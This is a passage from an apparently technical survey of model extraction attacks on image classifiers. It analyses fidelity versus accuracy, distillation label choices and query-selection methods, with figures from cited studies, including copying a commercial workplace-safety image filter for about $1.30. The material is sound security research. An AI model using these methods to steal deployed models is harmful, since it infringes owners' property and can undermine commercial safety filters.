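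Other experiments show more clearly that fidelity can exceed the accuracy of the model being copied. In Stanton and colleagues' distillation experiments, a student agreed with its ImageNet teacher on 85.5% of test images, although the teacher's accuracy was 74.8%. On CIFAR-100, the figures were about 77.2% and 70.5%. *Unlocking High-Fidelity Learning* (Xiao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used a training procedure designed to raise fidelity and reached 98.99% against a CIFAR-10 victim with 90.13% accuracy. Both models can be right on at most 90.13% of test images, so the substitute must have given the same wrong label as the victim on at least 8.86%, or about 90% of the victim's errors. An exact copy, which equation solving can produce, has 100% fidelity however inaccurate the victim is.

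Substitutes tend to match more accurate victims more closely, but not always. With 45,000 CIFAR-10 queries, ResNet-34 substitutes reached 91.95%, 93.50% and 96.84% fidelity against the three victims, ordered from least to most accurate. SimpleNet substitutes reached 90.61%, 91.41% and 90.33%, so the most accurate victim was the hardest for them to match. The gap was far larger with artificial images, where fidelity was 68.35%, 68.34% and 51.01%.

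Oliynyk and colleagues attribute this reversal to pretraining. The SimpleNet substitutes were trained from scratch, while the most accurate victim and all the ResNet substitutes were pretrained on ImageNet. But pretraining could equally have helped the ResNet substitutes match that victim. With three victims that differ in both accuracy and training, the experiment can't show how much of the higher fidelity is due to accuracy alone.

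### Agreement without copying

Two models can agree often even if neither has learned anything from the other. Stanton and colleagues give the example of three models trained independently, with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. At these accuracies, the first and third can agree on at most 60% of inputs, while the second and third must agree on at least 70%. Judged by raw agreement, the 75% model would therefore seem a better copy of the 95% model than the 55% model does, although neither was trained to copy it.

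One way to correct for this is to calculate how often two models would agree if their errors were independent, meaning that an error by one made an error by the other neither more nor less likely. Both would be right on $ab$ of the inputs and both wrong on $(1-a)(1-b)$. With $K$ classes and wrong answers spread evenly over the $K-1$ wrong labels, they would choose the same wrong label in one of $K-1$ such cases:

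$$F_{\text{ind}} = ab + \frac{(1-a)(1-b)}{K-1}$$

Goel, Strüber and colleagues use this correction to compare language models on multiple-choice questions in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). They note that two independent models with 90% accuracy would both be right on 81% of questions. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, calculates that two independent observers with 95% accuracy would match on 90.5% of images, a figure that counts any two wrong answers as a match.

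The distinction matters for theft. *Error consistency*, a score that *Beyond accuracy* (2020) uses to compare image classifiers with people, looks only at whether each answer is right or wrong. Two models that were always wrong in different ways would therefore count as perfectly consistent. Goel and colleagues count different wrong labels as disagreement, which matches the definition of fidelity. They then express agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that would be possible:

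$$\kappa = \frac{F-F_{\text{ind}}}{1-F_{\text{ind}}}$$

A value of 0 means no more agreement than independent errors would produce, and 1 means complete agreement. For the two copies of the SimpleNet victim, the correction reverses the ranking:

| Substitute | Fidelity | Expected with independent errors | $\kappa$ | Highest possible $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 91.95% | 88.39% | 0.31 | 0.61 |
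| SimpleNet | 90.61% | 82.92% | 0.45 | 0.91 |

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) interpret $\kappa$ for two equally accurate classifiers as the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other if it gave the rest independently. The SimpleNet substitute is nearly as accurate as the victim, and agrees with it about as often as if it had copied 45% of the victim's answers and given the rest independently.

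But Klein and colleagues warn that $\kappa$ cannot be high when accuracies differ substantially. The last column shows the effect. The ResNet-34 is 4.53 points more accurate than the victim and must disagree with it on at least 4.53% of inputs, so its $\kappa$ could not have exceeded 0.61. Both substitutes reach about half of their maximum $\kappa$. The ResNet-34's lower $\kappa$ is therefore partly due to its higher accuracy, and doesn't by itself show that it learned less from the victim.

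A more serious problem is that real classifiers don't make independent errors, because some images are hard for all of them. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (2021), Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues separately trained pairs of networks with the same architecture and settings, and measured how often they disagreed. Two networks that each have an error rate of 8% could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 16% of images. In practice, the disagreement rate was close to the error rate on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. This held even when both networks trained on the same images and differed only in their random starting weights or the order of the images.

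Jiang and colleagues prove that networks disagree with each other as often as they err, on average, if they are collectively well calibrated. Suppose that 70% of training runs label certain images "cat". Good calibration means that about 70% of those images really are cats. A network is then as likely to agree with another network's label as with the true one. Experiments suggest that networks are nearly this well calibrated, but the proof does not explain why.

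Fidelity close to the victim's accuracy can therefore arise without any theft. If their errors were independent, two separately trained networks with 91.76% accuracy would agree on 84.3% of inputs, but Jiang and colleagues' result implies agreement on about 92%. The SimpleNet substitute's fidelity of 90.61% is no higher than that. The comparison is rough, because the substitute's accuracy is slightly below 91.76% and Jiang and colleagues tested other architectures, but raw fidelity gives little reason to think that this substitute learned anything specific to its victim.

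The SimpleNet substitute might also have made many of its copied errors anyway. If two equally accurate networks agree as often as each is right, copied errors equal lost answers, by the identity $F-a=C-L$. Lost answers also equal corrected errors, because the networks are equally accurate. Each network therefore corrects as many of the other's errors as it shares. The substitute gave a different wrong label on 17% of the victim's errors. If a separately trained network did the same, and the remaining 83% were split evenly between shared and corrected errors, it would share 41.5% of the victim's errors, close to the 43.57% that the substitute "copied".

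### The control-student test

Stanton and colleagues propose a way to test why a student agrees with its teacher. They train a second teacher independently of the first, then distil a control student from it by the same procedure used for the real student. They then measure how often each student agrees with the first teacher. If the real student agrees with that teacher much more often than the control does, it has learned something particular to the teacher. If both students agree with it about equally often, the agreement comes from general competence at the task.

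They ran this test on CIFAR-100, using single networks and groups of up to five networks as teachers. The control students often had "nearly as good test agreement with the teacher" as the real students, so most of the real students' measured fidelity was not specific to their teachers.

An attacker usually can't run the test, because it requires a second victim trained for the same task. A researcher who trained the victim for an experiment can run it by training one more victim and one more substitute. Without this control, a prospective attacker can still use fidelity to predict how often the substitute's label will match the victim's, but can't tell how much of that agreement is due to the queries.

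Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, extend the test by scoring the teacher's correct and wrong answers separately. They trained more than 4,000 networks on images, sound and text, and compared distilled students with two kinds of control. One trained normally from the teacher's starting weights but saw the data in a different order. The other went through distillation with a dummy teacher that gave every class the same probability. For each group of answers, they subtracted the control's agreement with the teacher from the student's:

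$$\Delta = \text{student's agreement} - \text{control's agreement}$$

The gain over the controls was often small and varied between datasets. Where it was substantial, it was usually larger for the teacher's wrong answers than for its correct ones, and this difference grew as training relied more on the teacher.

This result is compatible with Oliynyk and colleagues' finding that substitutes reproduce correct answers far better than errors, because that study measured total agreement, while Mason-Williams and colleagues measured what distillation adds. A competent network matches most of the teacher's correct answers without distillation. If a control already matches 95% of the teacher's correct answers and 40% of its errors, distillation can add at most 5 percentage points to the first figure but up to 60 to the second. This difference in room for improvement may explain part of the asymmetry.

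Together, the two results suggest that a substitute's correct answers mostly reflect the task and that its errors are more likely to reveal copying. But the students in Mason-Williams and colleagues' experiments also trained on true labels, which an attacker may not have. A similar test of substitutes trained only on a victim's answers would give more direct evidence about theft.

### Checking published scores

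The limits on fidelity can also expose mistakes in published results. Xiao and colleagues compared their training procedure with three existing attacks, including ActiveThief, which selects its queries from a pool of public images. They report that the original ActiveThief, used against an SVHN victim with 94.30% accuracy, produced a substitute with 90.23% fidelity and 69.31% accuracy.

These three numbers cannot all be correct for one test set. The two accuracies differ by 24.99 points, so fidelity can be at most 75.01%. Fidelity also exceeds the substitute's accuracy by 20.92 points, so by the identity $F-b=C-R$, the substitute would have to copy the victim's errors on at least 20.92% of the test images, but the victim misclassified only 5.70%.

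Averaging doesn't explain the discrepancy. Xiao and colleagues report means over five trials, but the upper limit applies to each trial, so it also applies to the means. Different evaluation sets don't explain it either, because they define accuracy and fidelity on the same set.

ActiveThief's accuracy figure, 69.31%, is probably the wrong one. The other two original attacks on this victim had accuracies of 91.36% and 90.22%, and ActiveThief itself had between 90.74% and 93.15% once Xiao and colleagues added parts of their procedure. A misprint would not affect their claims about fidelity, but it would make the full procedure appear to raise ActiveThief's accuracy by almost 24 points.

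Only one other pair of scores among the 90 in the same table breaks a limit. A copy of a film-review classifier has 95.23% fidelity, although the accuracies of the copy and the victim allow at most 95.15%. Rounding can't explain an excess this large, but a slight difference in how the victim's accuracy was measured could.

Scores within the limits can still be wrong. In a test of defences on CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues report a substitute with 87.13% fidelity and 96.17% accuracy. The defence had lowered the victim's accuracy by 1.03 points to 89.10%, so fidelity could lie anywhere between 85.27% and 92.93%, and the reported figure is within that range. But without the defence, the same attack produced a substitute with only 87.18% accuracy. If both accuracy figures are right, the defence made the substitute about nine points more accurate, which suggests another misprint that checking against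 the limits would not reveal.

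## Choosing the labels: the truth, the victim's answer or its probabilities

An attacker can label each training photograph with its true class (if available), the single class the victim model predicts, or the victim's probabilities for all the classes. This choice affects which errors the substitute makes, even when the photographs and architecture are the same.

Suppose the victim mistakes a fox for a dog, giving "dog" 60%, "fox" 35% and "cat" 5%. The true label puts 100% on "fox" and the hard label puts 100% on "dog". The soft label keeps the victim's probabilities, so "dog" still ranks first, with "fox" a fairly close second.

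### Mixing the truth with the victim's answers

Hinton and colleagues trained students on true labels and soft labels at once by adding two cross-entropy losses. With a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 on the victim's part, the combined loss is

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,H(y,\,p) \;+\; \lambda\,T^2\,H\big(q^{(T)},\,p^{(T)}\big)$$

Here $y$ is the true label, $p$ the substitute's probabilities and $q$ the victim's. The superscript marks probabilities computed after dividing the logits by the temperature $T$. Papers usually write the weight as $\alpha$, but Mason-Williams and colleagues apply it to the teacher's term and Stanton and colleagues apply it to the true labels, so $\alpha = 0.9$ has opposite meanings in the two papers.

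At $T=1$ the two losses reduce to one. Cross-entropy is linear in its target, so the combined loss equals ordinary training on a blended label, $(1-\lambda)y+\lambda q$. For the fox, the blend is as follows:

| Weight on the victim ($\lambda$) | "fox" | "dog" | "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (truth only) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 67.5% | 30% | 2.5% |
| 0.9 | 41.5% | 54% | 4.5% |
| 1 (victim only) | 35% | 60% | 5% |

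The blend favours the victim's wrong class only when

$$\lambda > \frac{1}{1+q_{\text{wrong}}-q_{\text{true}}}$$

which for this photograph means above 0.8. If the victim had given "dog" 95% and "fox" 3%, the threshold would be 0.52, and with a hard label it is 0.5. As the weight rises, the victim's most confident mistakes are therefore the first to displace the truth. When the victim is right, the blend favours the true class at every weight, so $\lambda$ changes the favoured class only on the victim's errors.

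Mason-Williams and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the gradient. For a wrong class $k$, the loss changes with the substitute's logit at the rate $p_k-\lambda q_k$. Training therefore raises that logit whenever $p_k$ is below $\lambda q_k$, and the victim's influence grows with both the weight $\lambda$ and the victim's confidence $q_k$.

At $\lambda=0$ the victim has no influence on the substitute, so the two models agree mainly where both have learned the right answer. Otherwise they agree only when they make the same mistake, as networks often do on hard images. At $\lambda=1$ the substitute learns only from the victim's answers, which is the only option for attackers without true labels. Stanton and colleagues found that adding true labels tends to lower fidelity. Hinton and colleagues, who cared about accuracy, generally got their best results with some weight on the true labels,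 but considerably less than on the soft ones. They explain that a small student typically can't match its teacher exactly, so it helps if its deviations are towards the right answer.

### What the probabilities add

Hinton and colleagues showed how much information soft labels carry by removing every image of the digit 3 from a student's training set. Hard labels would then have contained no information about 3s, but the soft labels still included a small probability of 3 for some other digits, such as a 2 that looked slightly like a 3. The student misclassified 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. Most of these errors occurred because the constant added to the logit for "3" was too low. After the researchers raised it, the student classified 98.6% of the threes correctly, although they had used the test set to choose the new value.

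Soft labels also help in attacks. Oliynyk and colleagues list six earlier papers that compared hard and soft labels, all of which found that substitutes did better with soft ones. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues, 2025) found that soft labels also made distilled image classifiers more accurate, especially when the student had few training images.

The temperature controls how much the small probabilities matter. It never changes which class is most probable, so a wrong answer from the victim stays wrong at any temperature. Hinton and colleagues show that at high temperatures, training comes close to matching the two models' logits directly, including those of very unlikely classes. The loss includes a factor of $T^2$ because the gradients from the soft labels shrink roughly in proportion to $1/T^2$. Without this factor, raising the temperature would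 also reduce the weight of the victim's labels in training.

The best temperature depends on how confident the victim is. Stanton and colleagues used teachers that were almost certain of the right answer on their training images. At $T=1$ the soft labels were close to hard ones, and a student learned no more from three such networks combined than from one. At $T=4$ combining them helped. Mason-Williams and colleagues used an ImageNet teacher and put 90% of the weight on it. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowered the student's agreement with the teacher from 76.5% to 73.6% and its accuracy from 70.3% to 67.8%, although the two models' full probability distributions moved closer together. An attacker who needs the victim's probabilities to test whether records were in its training data might accept that trade-off, but one who needs matching labels would not.

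### How a substitute corrects the labels it learned from

The SimpleNet copy of the SimpleNet victim learned only from the victim's hard labels, yet it corrected 325 of the victim's 824 test errors. One explanation is that the victim's mistakes acted as label noise, meaning scattered wrong labels in a training set.

Suppose the queries include 100 similar photographs of foxes, and the victim labels 90 of them "fox" and 10 "dog", with no pattern to the mistakes. A substitute that can't distinguish the ten mislabeled photographs from the rest must give all 100 the same probabilities. Its loss is lowest when it gives "fox" 90% and "dog" 10%, so it labels every photograph "fox" and corrects all ten errors. If the victim keeps making mistakes at this rate, the substitute will have 100% accuracy and 90% fidelity on new photographs of the same kind.

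A large network could instead memorise the ten exceptions. The loss is about 0.325 per photograph, or 32.5 in total, and memorising every label would bring it close to zero. The errors disappear only if the training includes regularisation, meaning something that discourages memorising. One of the most common techniques adds to the loss a penalty for large weights. If memorising the exceptions would raise the penalty by more than 32.5, the training favours the simpler network that answers "fox" for every photograph.

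Regularisation doesn't remove systematic mistakes. If the ten foxes are all standing in snow, and the victim mistakes every fox in snow for a dog, the substitute can learn this as a simple rule. It will then repeat the error on new photographs.

Soft labels can change which of the victim's errors a substitute copies. Suppose the victim labels three of five similar foxes "dog", with 55% for "dog" and 45% for "fox", and labels the other two "fox", with 95% for "fox" and 5% for "dog". Most of the hard labels are "dog", so a substitute that is trained on them and can't tell the five apart labels them all "dog". It gets none right and agrees with the victim on three. The soft labels average 65% for "fox", so the same substitute trained on them labels all five "fox". It gets all five right but agrees with the victim on only two.

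But the victim's errors may also be missing from the training labels. Oliynyk and colleagues took the 45,000 images for this attack from CIFAR-10's training set, the same data the victim was trained on. Networks usually classify nearly all their training images correctly, so the attacker probably received few wrong labels.

In Mason-Williams and colleagues' experiments on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the teacher was right on only 60.5% of test images but 99.98% of its training images, so its labels for the training images were almost identical to the true ones. Students trained with 90% of the weight on the teacher agreed with it on 84.9% of test images, compared with 84.7% for controls trained on true labels alone.

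The researchers then trained another teacher on randomly distorted images, which made memorising harder. Its accuracy fell to 84.0% on the training images but rose to 63.9% on the test images. Distillation from this teacher raised agreement by 6.0 points, compared with 0.2 for the first teacher. On the test images that the teacher got wrong, agreement rose by about 12 points, compared with about 0.2 for the first teacher. A victim's labels can pass on its errors only if some of them are wrong or at least give noticeable probabilities to wrong classes.

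### When the victim is far better than the substitute

In their large ImageNet attack, Jagielski and colleagues compared substitutes trained on the same images with either ImageNet's true labels or the victim's probabilities (soft labels). The victim had learned from a billion Instagram images that the attacker could not obtain. The attacker had ImageNet's public training images and used either all 1.3 million or 10% of them. The substitutes were two standard networks, one with 50 layers and one with 200.

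The scores are more lenient than those used so far. Top-5 accuracy is the share of test images whose true label is among the substitute's five highest-ranked classes. Top-5 fidelity is presumably the share for which the victim's first choice is among those five. Each cell below gives accuracy, then fidelity.

| Substitute | Training images used | True labels | Victim's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
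| 50 layers | 10% | 81.86% / 82.95% | 82.71% / 84.18% |
| 200 layers | 10% | 83.50% / 84.96% | 84.81% / 86.36% |
| 50 layers | 100% | 92.45% / 93.93% | 93.00% / 94.64% |
| 200 layers | 100% | 93.70% / 95.11% | 94.26% / 96.24% |

Training on the victim's labels raised both accuracy and fidelity in all four comparisons, because the victim was much more accurate than the substitutes. Its top-5 accuracy was 97.2%, so it correctly classified many images that a substitute trained on true labels got wrong. When a substitute learns to classify those images correctly, it also agrees with the victim more often.

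Fidelity rose by only 0.7 to 1.4 points. Substitutes that had learned nothing from the victim already had a fidelity of 83% to 95% because they were competent at the task. Top-5 scores also hide some of the conflict between accuracy and fidelity. If one of "fox" and "dog" is the true label and the other is the victim's answer, a substitute that lists both among its five classes counts as both accurate and faithful.

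Jagielski and colleagues also gave the attacker only the victim's five highest probabilities instead of all 1,000. Every score stayed within 0.4 points of the earlier results, and most were slightly higher. Hiding the smaller probabilities would therefore have done little to stop this attack.

### When the victim is no better than the substitute

In self-distillation, the student has the same architecture as the teacher. Stanton and colleagues trained students on a single teacher's soft labels for CIFAR-100. The students became more accurate than the teacher, so they cannot have matched it. When the researchers added computer-generated images to the training set, the students' fidelity rose and their accuracy fell towards the teacher's.

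They then replaced the single teacher with an ensemble, separately trained networks whose probabilities they averaged. With an ensemble of three, which was more accurate than any student, fidelity and accuracy rose together. Hinton and colleagues had seen a similar benefit in speech recognition. Their ensemble of ten networks classified 61.1% of sound frames correctly. A single network distilled from that ensemble classified 60.8% correctly, compared with 58.9% for a single network trained in the ordinary way.

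Stanton and colleagues' networks classified film reviews as positive or negative. With only two classes, two networks that misclassify the same review must give the same answer, so the published scores are enough to calculate how many errors each student copied and how many it corrected. The last three columns are shares of all test reviews.

| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Fidelity | Copied errors | Corrected errors | Lost answers |
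|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 network | 79.4% | 80.4% | 86.5% | 13.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% |
| 3 networks | 81.8% | 81.1% | 89.8% | 13.4% | 4.7% | 5.4% |
| 5 networks | 82.2% | 81.2% | 90.8% | 13.7% | 4.1% | 5.1% |

Averaging five networks lowered the teacher's error by 2.9 points, but only the errors that students corrected became rarer, not the ones they copied. This fits the label-noise explanation, because averaging cancels mistakes peculiar to one network, which a student would tend to correct anyway, and leaves the systematic mistakes, which students copy.

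Even with ensembles, accuracy and fidelity don't always rise together. When Stanton and colleagues tried ensembles of up to 12 networks on CIFAR-100, the student's accuracy improved little beyond about four networks, while its agreement with the teacher kept rising.

### The rule and its recent tests

These results suggest comparing the victim with the model that the attacker could have trained on true labels for the same inputs. If the victim is much more accurate than that model, using its labels should raise both accuracy and fidelity. If the two are about equally accurate, giving the victim's labels more weight should raise fidelity but change accuracy little. If the victim is less accurate, fidelity should rise and accuracy should fall.

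Mason-Williams and colleagues' experiments varied the weight on the teacher, so they test the first two cases. On TinyImageNet, the students had the same architecture as the teacher trained on distorted images, and that teacher's accuracy was 63.9%. On ImageNet, 18-layer students learned from a 50-layer teacher with 80.9% accuracy.

| Weight on the teacher | TinyImageNet: fidelity | TinyImageNet: accuracy | ImageNet: fidelity | ImageNet: accuracy |
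|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.4% | 64.0% | 73.6% | 68.0% |
| 0.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 74.4% | 68.7% |
| 0.5 | 84.6% | 64.4% | 76.1% | 70.0% |
| 0.9 | 86.4% | 64.2% | 76.5% | 70.3% |

Both results fit the rule. With the equal teacher, fidelity rose by 6.0 points and accuracy by 0.2, so the number of copied errors minus corrected errors grew by 5.8 points, by the identity $F-b=C-R$. With the better teacher, fidelity rose by 2.9 points and accuracy by 2.3.

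Lanzillotta and colleagues varied the gap between teacher and student in another way. They trained the teacher on all of CIFAR-100 and gave students of the same architecture only part of it, with either true labels or the teacher's soft labels:

| Share of training images | Accuracy with true labels | Accuracy with the teacher's soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.4% | 22.2% |
| 10% | 35.4% | 60.8% |
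| 40% | 65.7% | 74.4% |
| 100% | 74.4% | 76.5% |

The soft labels helped least when the student had as many images as the teacher. Across dataset sizes, the students that gained most in accuracy also tended to gain most in fidelity. This is compatible with the findings of Stanton and colleagues, since most of these students had a teacher trained on far more data, although Lanzillotta and colleagues present the two results as a contrast. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between agreement and performance.

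The 2.1-point gain with all the images shows that soft labels can improve accuracy even when the teacher has no advantage. Some of this kind of benefit doesn't come from the teacher. In the TinyImageNet experiment, Mason-Williams and colleagues got their highest accuracy, 65.7%, by blending the true labels with equal probabilities for every class. Lanzillotta and colleagues gained only 0.5 points from a similar blend on CIFAR-100. The teacher's labels may have been less useful in the TinyImageNet experiment because Mason-Williams and colleagues kept the temperature at 1, whereas Lanzillotta and colleagues tuned it for each dataset.

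*On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) proves a related trade-off for the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's performance on its training data and on new data. A student that stays close to its teacher has a similar gap, so if the teacher's gap is large, the student can have a much smaller one only by diverging further. The theorem measures the distance between two training processes rather than agreement on labels, so it supports the rule only indirectly.

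Experiments with a weaker victim have produced mixed results. Lanzillotta and colleagues took networks pretrained on a large public image collection, adapted only their last layer to six smaller datasets, and used them as teachers. On photographs of food, the teacher was 70.8% accurate. Students trained on true labels reached 81.8% and those trained on the teacher's soft labels reached 75.1%, as the rule predicts. But on photographs of cars, where the teacher was only 55.0% accurate, soft labels gave higher accuracy, at 73.8% compared with 70.2% for true labels.

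The accuracies in the cars experiment imply that the student was right and the teacher wrong on at least 18.8% of the images, so the student's fidelity was at most 81.2%. One possible reason is that the teacher's last layer had been fitted to the same photographs the student trained on, so its labels for them may have been much more accurate than its labels for new ones. An attacker who queries a victim with photographs it has never processed would not have that advantage. Neither this study nor that of Mason-Williams and colleagues tested tabular data, such as the census records used to predict income.

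## Choosing the queries: typical inputs or inputs where the victim is unusual

An attacker learns nothing from a query whose answer is certain in advance. Any competent classifier labels a clear photograph of a cat "cat", so that label doesn't distinguish the victim from other models. Competent classifiers differ on images near the boundary between two classes, on atypical images, and on images that some of them get wrong. Jagielski and colleagues likewise found that fidelity was easiest to achieve on the test images most typical of their class.

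A thief who wants only accuracy can ignore most of the unusual images. Suppose a victim sorts numbers between 0 and 1 into "low" and "high" at an unknown threshold. Ten random queries narrow the threshold to a gap that averages a sixth of the range, while ten queries that each halve the remaining gap narrow it to about a thousandth. But if the copy's users only send numbers below 0.2 or above 0.8, and the threshold lies in between, one query at 0.2 and one at 0.8 are enough to copy the victim perfectly on those inputs. The thief needs the exact threshold only if the copy must also agree with the victim between 0.2 and 0.8.

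*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example in which a straight line separates two classes and the task depends only on the middle stretch. An attacker can find the line's slope from two queries. If the boundary follows a different line at each end, an attacker who doesn't know which stretch matters must estimate five numbers instead of one, or nine if there are two extra lines at each end. An attacker who knows where the middle stretch lies still needs only the original slope, but a copy that is faithful on unusual inputs needs all nine.

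### A few labels and many unlabelled images

A thief may have plenty of ordinary images but want to pay for few answers. Semi-supervised learning suits this situation because it trains on a small labelled set and a large unlabelled one together. Jagielski and colleagues used a semi-supervised method called MixMatch, which guesses labels for the images that the attacker hasn't queried. For each of these, the program makes a few randomly altered versions, for instance by shifting or mirroring the image, and averages the substitute's probabilities for them. It then sharpens the average $\bar p$ into a guessed label $g$:

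$$g_k = \frac{\bar p_k^{\,1/T}}{\sum_j \bar p_j^{\,1/T}}$$

With $T = 0.5$, an average of 60% "cat", 30% "dog" and 10% "fox" becomes about 78%, 20% and 2%. The substitute trains on the guessed labels alongside the victim's real answers, and the guesses improve as the substitute does. The program also blends pairs of images and their labels, which discourages memorising. The method works because images of the same class tend to resemble each other, so a few labels can identify a large group.

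Jagielski and colleagues gave the attacker the victim's training images without their labels. The victims were 97.36% accurate on SVHN and 95.75% on CIFAR-10. Each cell below gives the substitute's accuracy, then its fidelity.

| Dataset | Training method | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Queried images only | 79.25% / 79.48% | 89.47% / 89.87% | 94.25% / 94.71% |
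| SVHN | MixMatch | 95.82% / 96.38% | 96.87% / 97.45% | 97.07% / 97.61% |
| CIFAR-10 | Queried images only | 53.35% / 53.61% | 73.47% / 73.96% | 86.51% / 87.37% |
| CIFAR-10 | MixMatch | 87.98% / 88.79% | 90.63% / 91.39% | 93.29% / 93.99% |

On both datasets, 250 queries with MixMatch produced a more accurate and more faithful substitute than 4,000 queries without it. Accuracy and fidelity rose together, as expected when a substitute is still weaker than an accurate victim.

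These copies could reach high fidelity without repeating most of the victim's errors. The SVHN victim misclassified 2.64% of test images. After 4,000 queries, the MixMatch copy's fidelity was 0.54 points higher than its accuracy, so it repeated the victim's errors on more images than it corrected them, by 0.54% of the test set. Repeated and corrected errors together can't exceed 2.64% of the images, so the copy repeated at most about 60% of the victim's errors, and perhaps as few as 20%.

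The substitute guesses labels using only the victim's earlier answers and the similarities between images, so the guessed labels can't reveal the victim's remaining errors. Two victims that gave the same 250 answers would lead to the same substitute, apart from chance differences in training, even if they disagreed on thousands of other images. Suppose one victim mistakes foxes in snow for dogs. If none of the queries shows a fox in snow, the guessed label for such an image will probably be "fox", because it resembles other foxes, and the substitute will correct the error.

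An attacker can also use unlabelled images without guessing their labels. In their ImageNet attack, Jagielski and colleagues rotated each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trained the substitute to recognise the rotation as well as the class. The attacker knows the rotation, so this task needs no queries. With victim labels for 10% of the images, adding the task raised the 200-layer substitute's top-5 accuracy from 84.81% to 86.17% and its top-5 fidelity from 86.36% to 88.16%. The 50-layer substitute gained much less.

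Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge*, used unlabelled images specifically to raise fidelity. Before sending any queries, they trained part of the substitute on such images, for example by having it match altered versions of the same picture. They then queried the victim with the images on which the substitute's predictions were least certain. One victim was a commercial filter that classifies images as safe or unsafe for the workplace. With 1,080 queries, which cost $1.30, their best copy reached 91.50% fidelity. A copy made from random queries without this pretraining reached 50.25%, about the same as random guessing.

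Most of that gain probably came from the preparatory training. Zhao and colleagues tried four versions of it with the same rule for choosing queries, and fidelity ranged from 58.75% to 91.50%. They didn't report accuracy, so the results don't show whether the best copy repeated the filter's mistakes or had learned the task better.

### What typical data are worth to a thief

Shafran and colleagues argue that access to typical data matters more to an attacker than a clever rule for choosing queries. Their CIFAR-10 victim was 95.54% accurate. An attacker who queried a random 10% of its training images got a copy that was 79.21% accurate, and one who queried 50% reached 92.09%. Adding queries from other sources improved accuracy by up to 50% for an attacker who had 1% of the training images, but by at most 1.4% for one who had half of them.

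They also found that copies trained on the true labels were about as accurate as copies trained on the victim's answers. An attacker who has typical images therefore needs only labels, which may cost less elsewhere. Shafran and colleagues estimate that commercial labelling of all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images would cost $2,000 to $2,400. At the higher price, an attack that needs 20 million queries saves money only if each query costs less than $0.00012, while one that needs 3,000 queries breaks even at $0.80 each. This comparison applies only to accuracy, because an attacker who wants to copy the victim's mistakes has to query the victim.

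### Searching for informative queries

The attacker usually can't tell in advance where the victim is unusual, but can look for inputs that the substitute finds difficult. The simplest method is uncertainty sampling, which queries the images with the highest entropy:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

If the substitute gives one photograph 86.7% "cat", 11.7% "dog" and 1.6% "fox", the entropy is about 0.44. If it gives a second photograph 40%, 35% and 25%, the entropy is about 1.08, so the attacker queries the victim with the second one. After receiving the victim's output, the attacker retrains the substitute and ranks the remaining images again.

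This ranking measures the substitute's uncertainty rather than the victim's. Zhao and colleagues point out that after only a few queries, the substitute's decision boundary may lie far from the victim's. The attacker then uses queries on images that are uncertain for a poor substitute but may be easy for the victim. The uncertain images may also resemble each other, so the victim's answers may largely repeat the same information.

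Oliynyk and colleagues used a method that addresses the second problem. The DeepFool algorithm estimates the smallest change to each image that would alter the label the substitute gives it. Images that need only a small change lie near the substitute's boundary. A second algorithm then selects a group of these images that differ from one another and from the images already queried.

The attacker can instead query the victim with altered images, using DeepFool to push each image just across the substitute's decision boundary. If the substitute now labels an image "dog" but the victim still labels it "cat", the two boundaries differ at that point, and training on the victim's label moves the substitute's boundary towards the victim's. However, the altered images may be unlike anything in the test set.

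Attackers without suitable images can train a second network, called a generator, to make them. The generator $G$ turns random numbers $z$ into images and learns to increase the difference $d$ between the outputs of the substitute $S$ and the victim $V$. The substitute learns to reduce it:

$$\min_S \max_G \; \mathbb{E}_z\big[d\big(S(G(z)),V(G(z))\big)\big]$$

As the substitute learns to match the victim on the generator's images, the generator produces new ones on which the two models disagree. This directly targets the agreement that fidelity measures, but on artificial images, which may not resemble those on which the attacker needs agreement. The method also takes many queries, because improving an image requires information about how small changes to it would affect the victim's output. An attacker without access to the victim's weights has to estimate this by sending more queries.

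### What the search gains

*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) compared several kinds of query while testing a defence. The victims were 95.6% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 96.2% accurate on SVHN. Each result gives accuracy, then fidelity.

| Queries | CIFAR-10: number | CIFAR-10: result | SVHN: number | SVHN: result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
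| Typical images, with MixMatch | 8,000 | 91.7% / 92.2% | 8,000 | 97.2% / 97.4% |
| Typical images, random | 9,000 | 65.7% / 66.0% | 24,000 | 95.6% / 95.3% |
| Images from another dataset, random | 9,000 | 64.0% / 64.2% | 24,000 | 92.5% / 92.5% |
| Altered images | 9,000 | 30.5% / 31.1% | 24,000 | 26.0% / 26.6% |
| Images generated for disagreement | 20 million | 87.15% / 88.0% | 2 million | 95.3% / 97.2% |

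Dziedzic and colleagues classify Papernot and colleagues' attack with altered images as aimed at fidelity, but it had the lowest fidelity and the lowest accuracy. Most of its queries were modifications of only 150 real images, so the substitute was trained on little of the variety in the test set. Low fidelity on ordinary test images doesn't show that such queries fail at their original purpose, which was to fool the victim. Papernot and colleagues did that with substitutes that were not very accurate.

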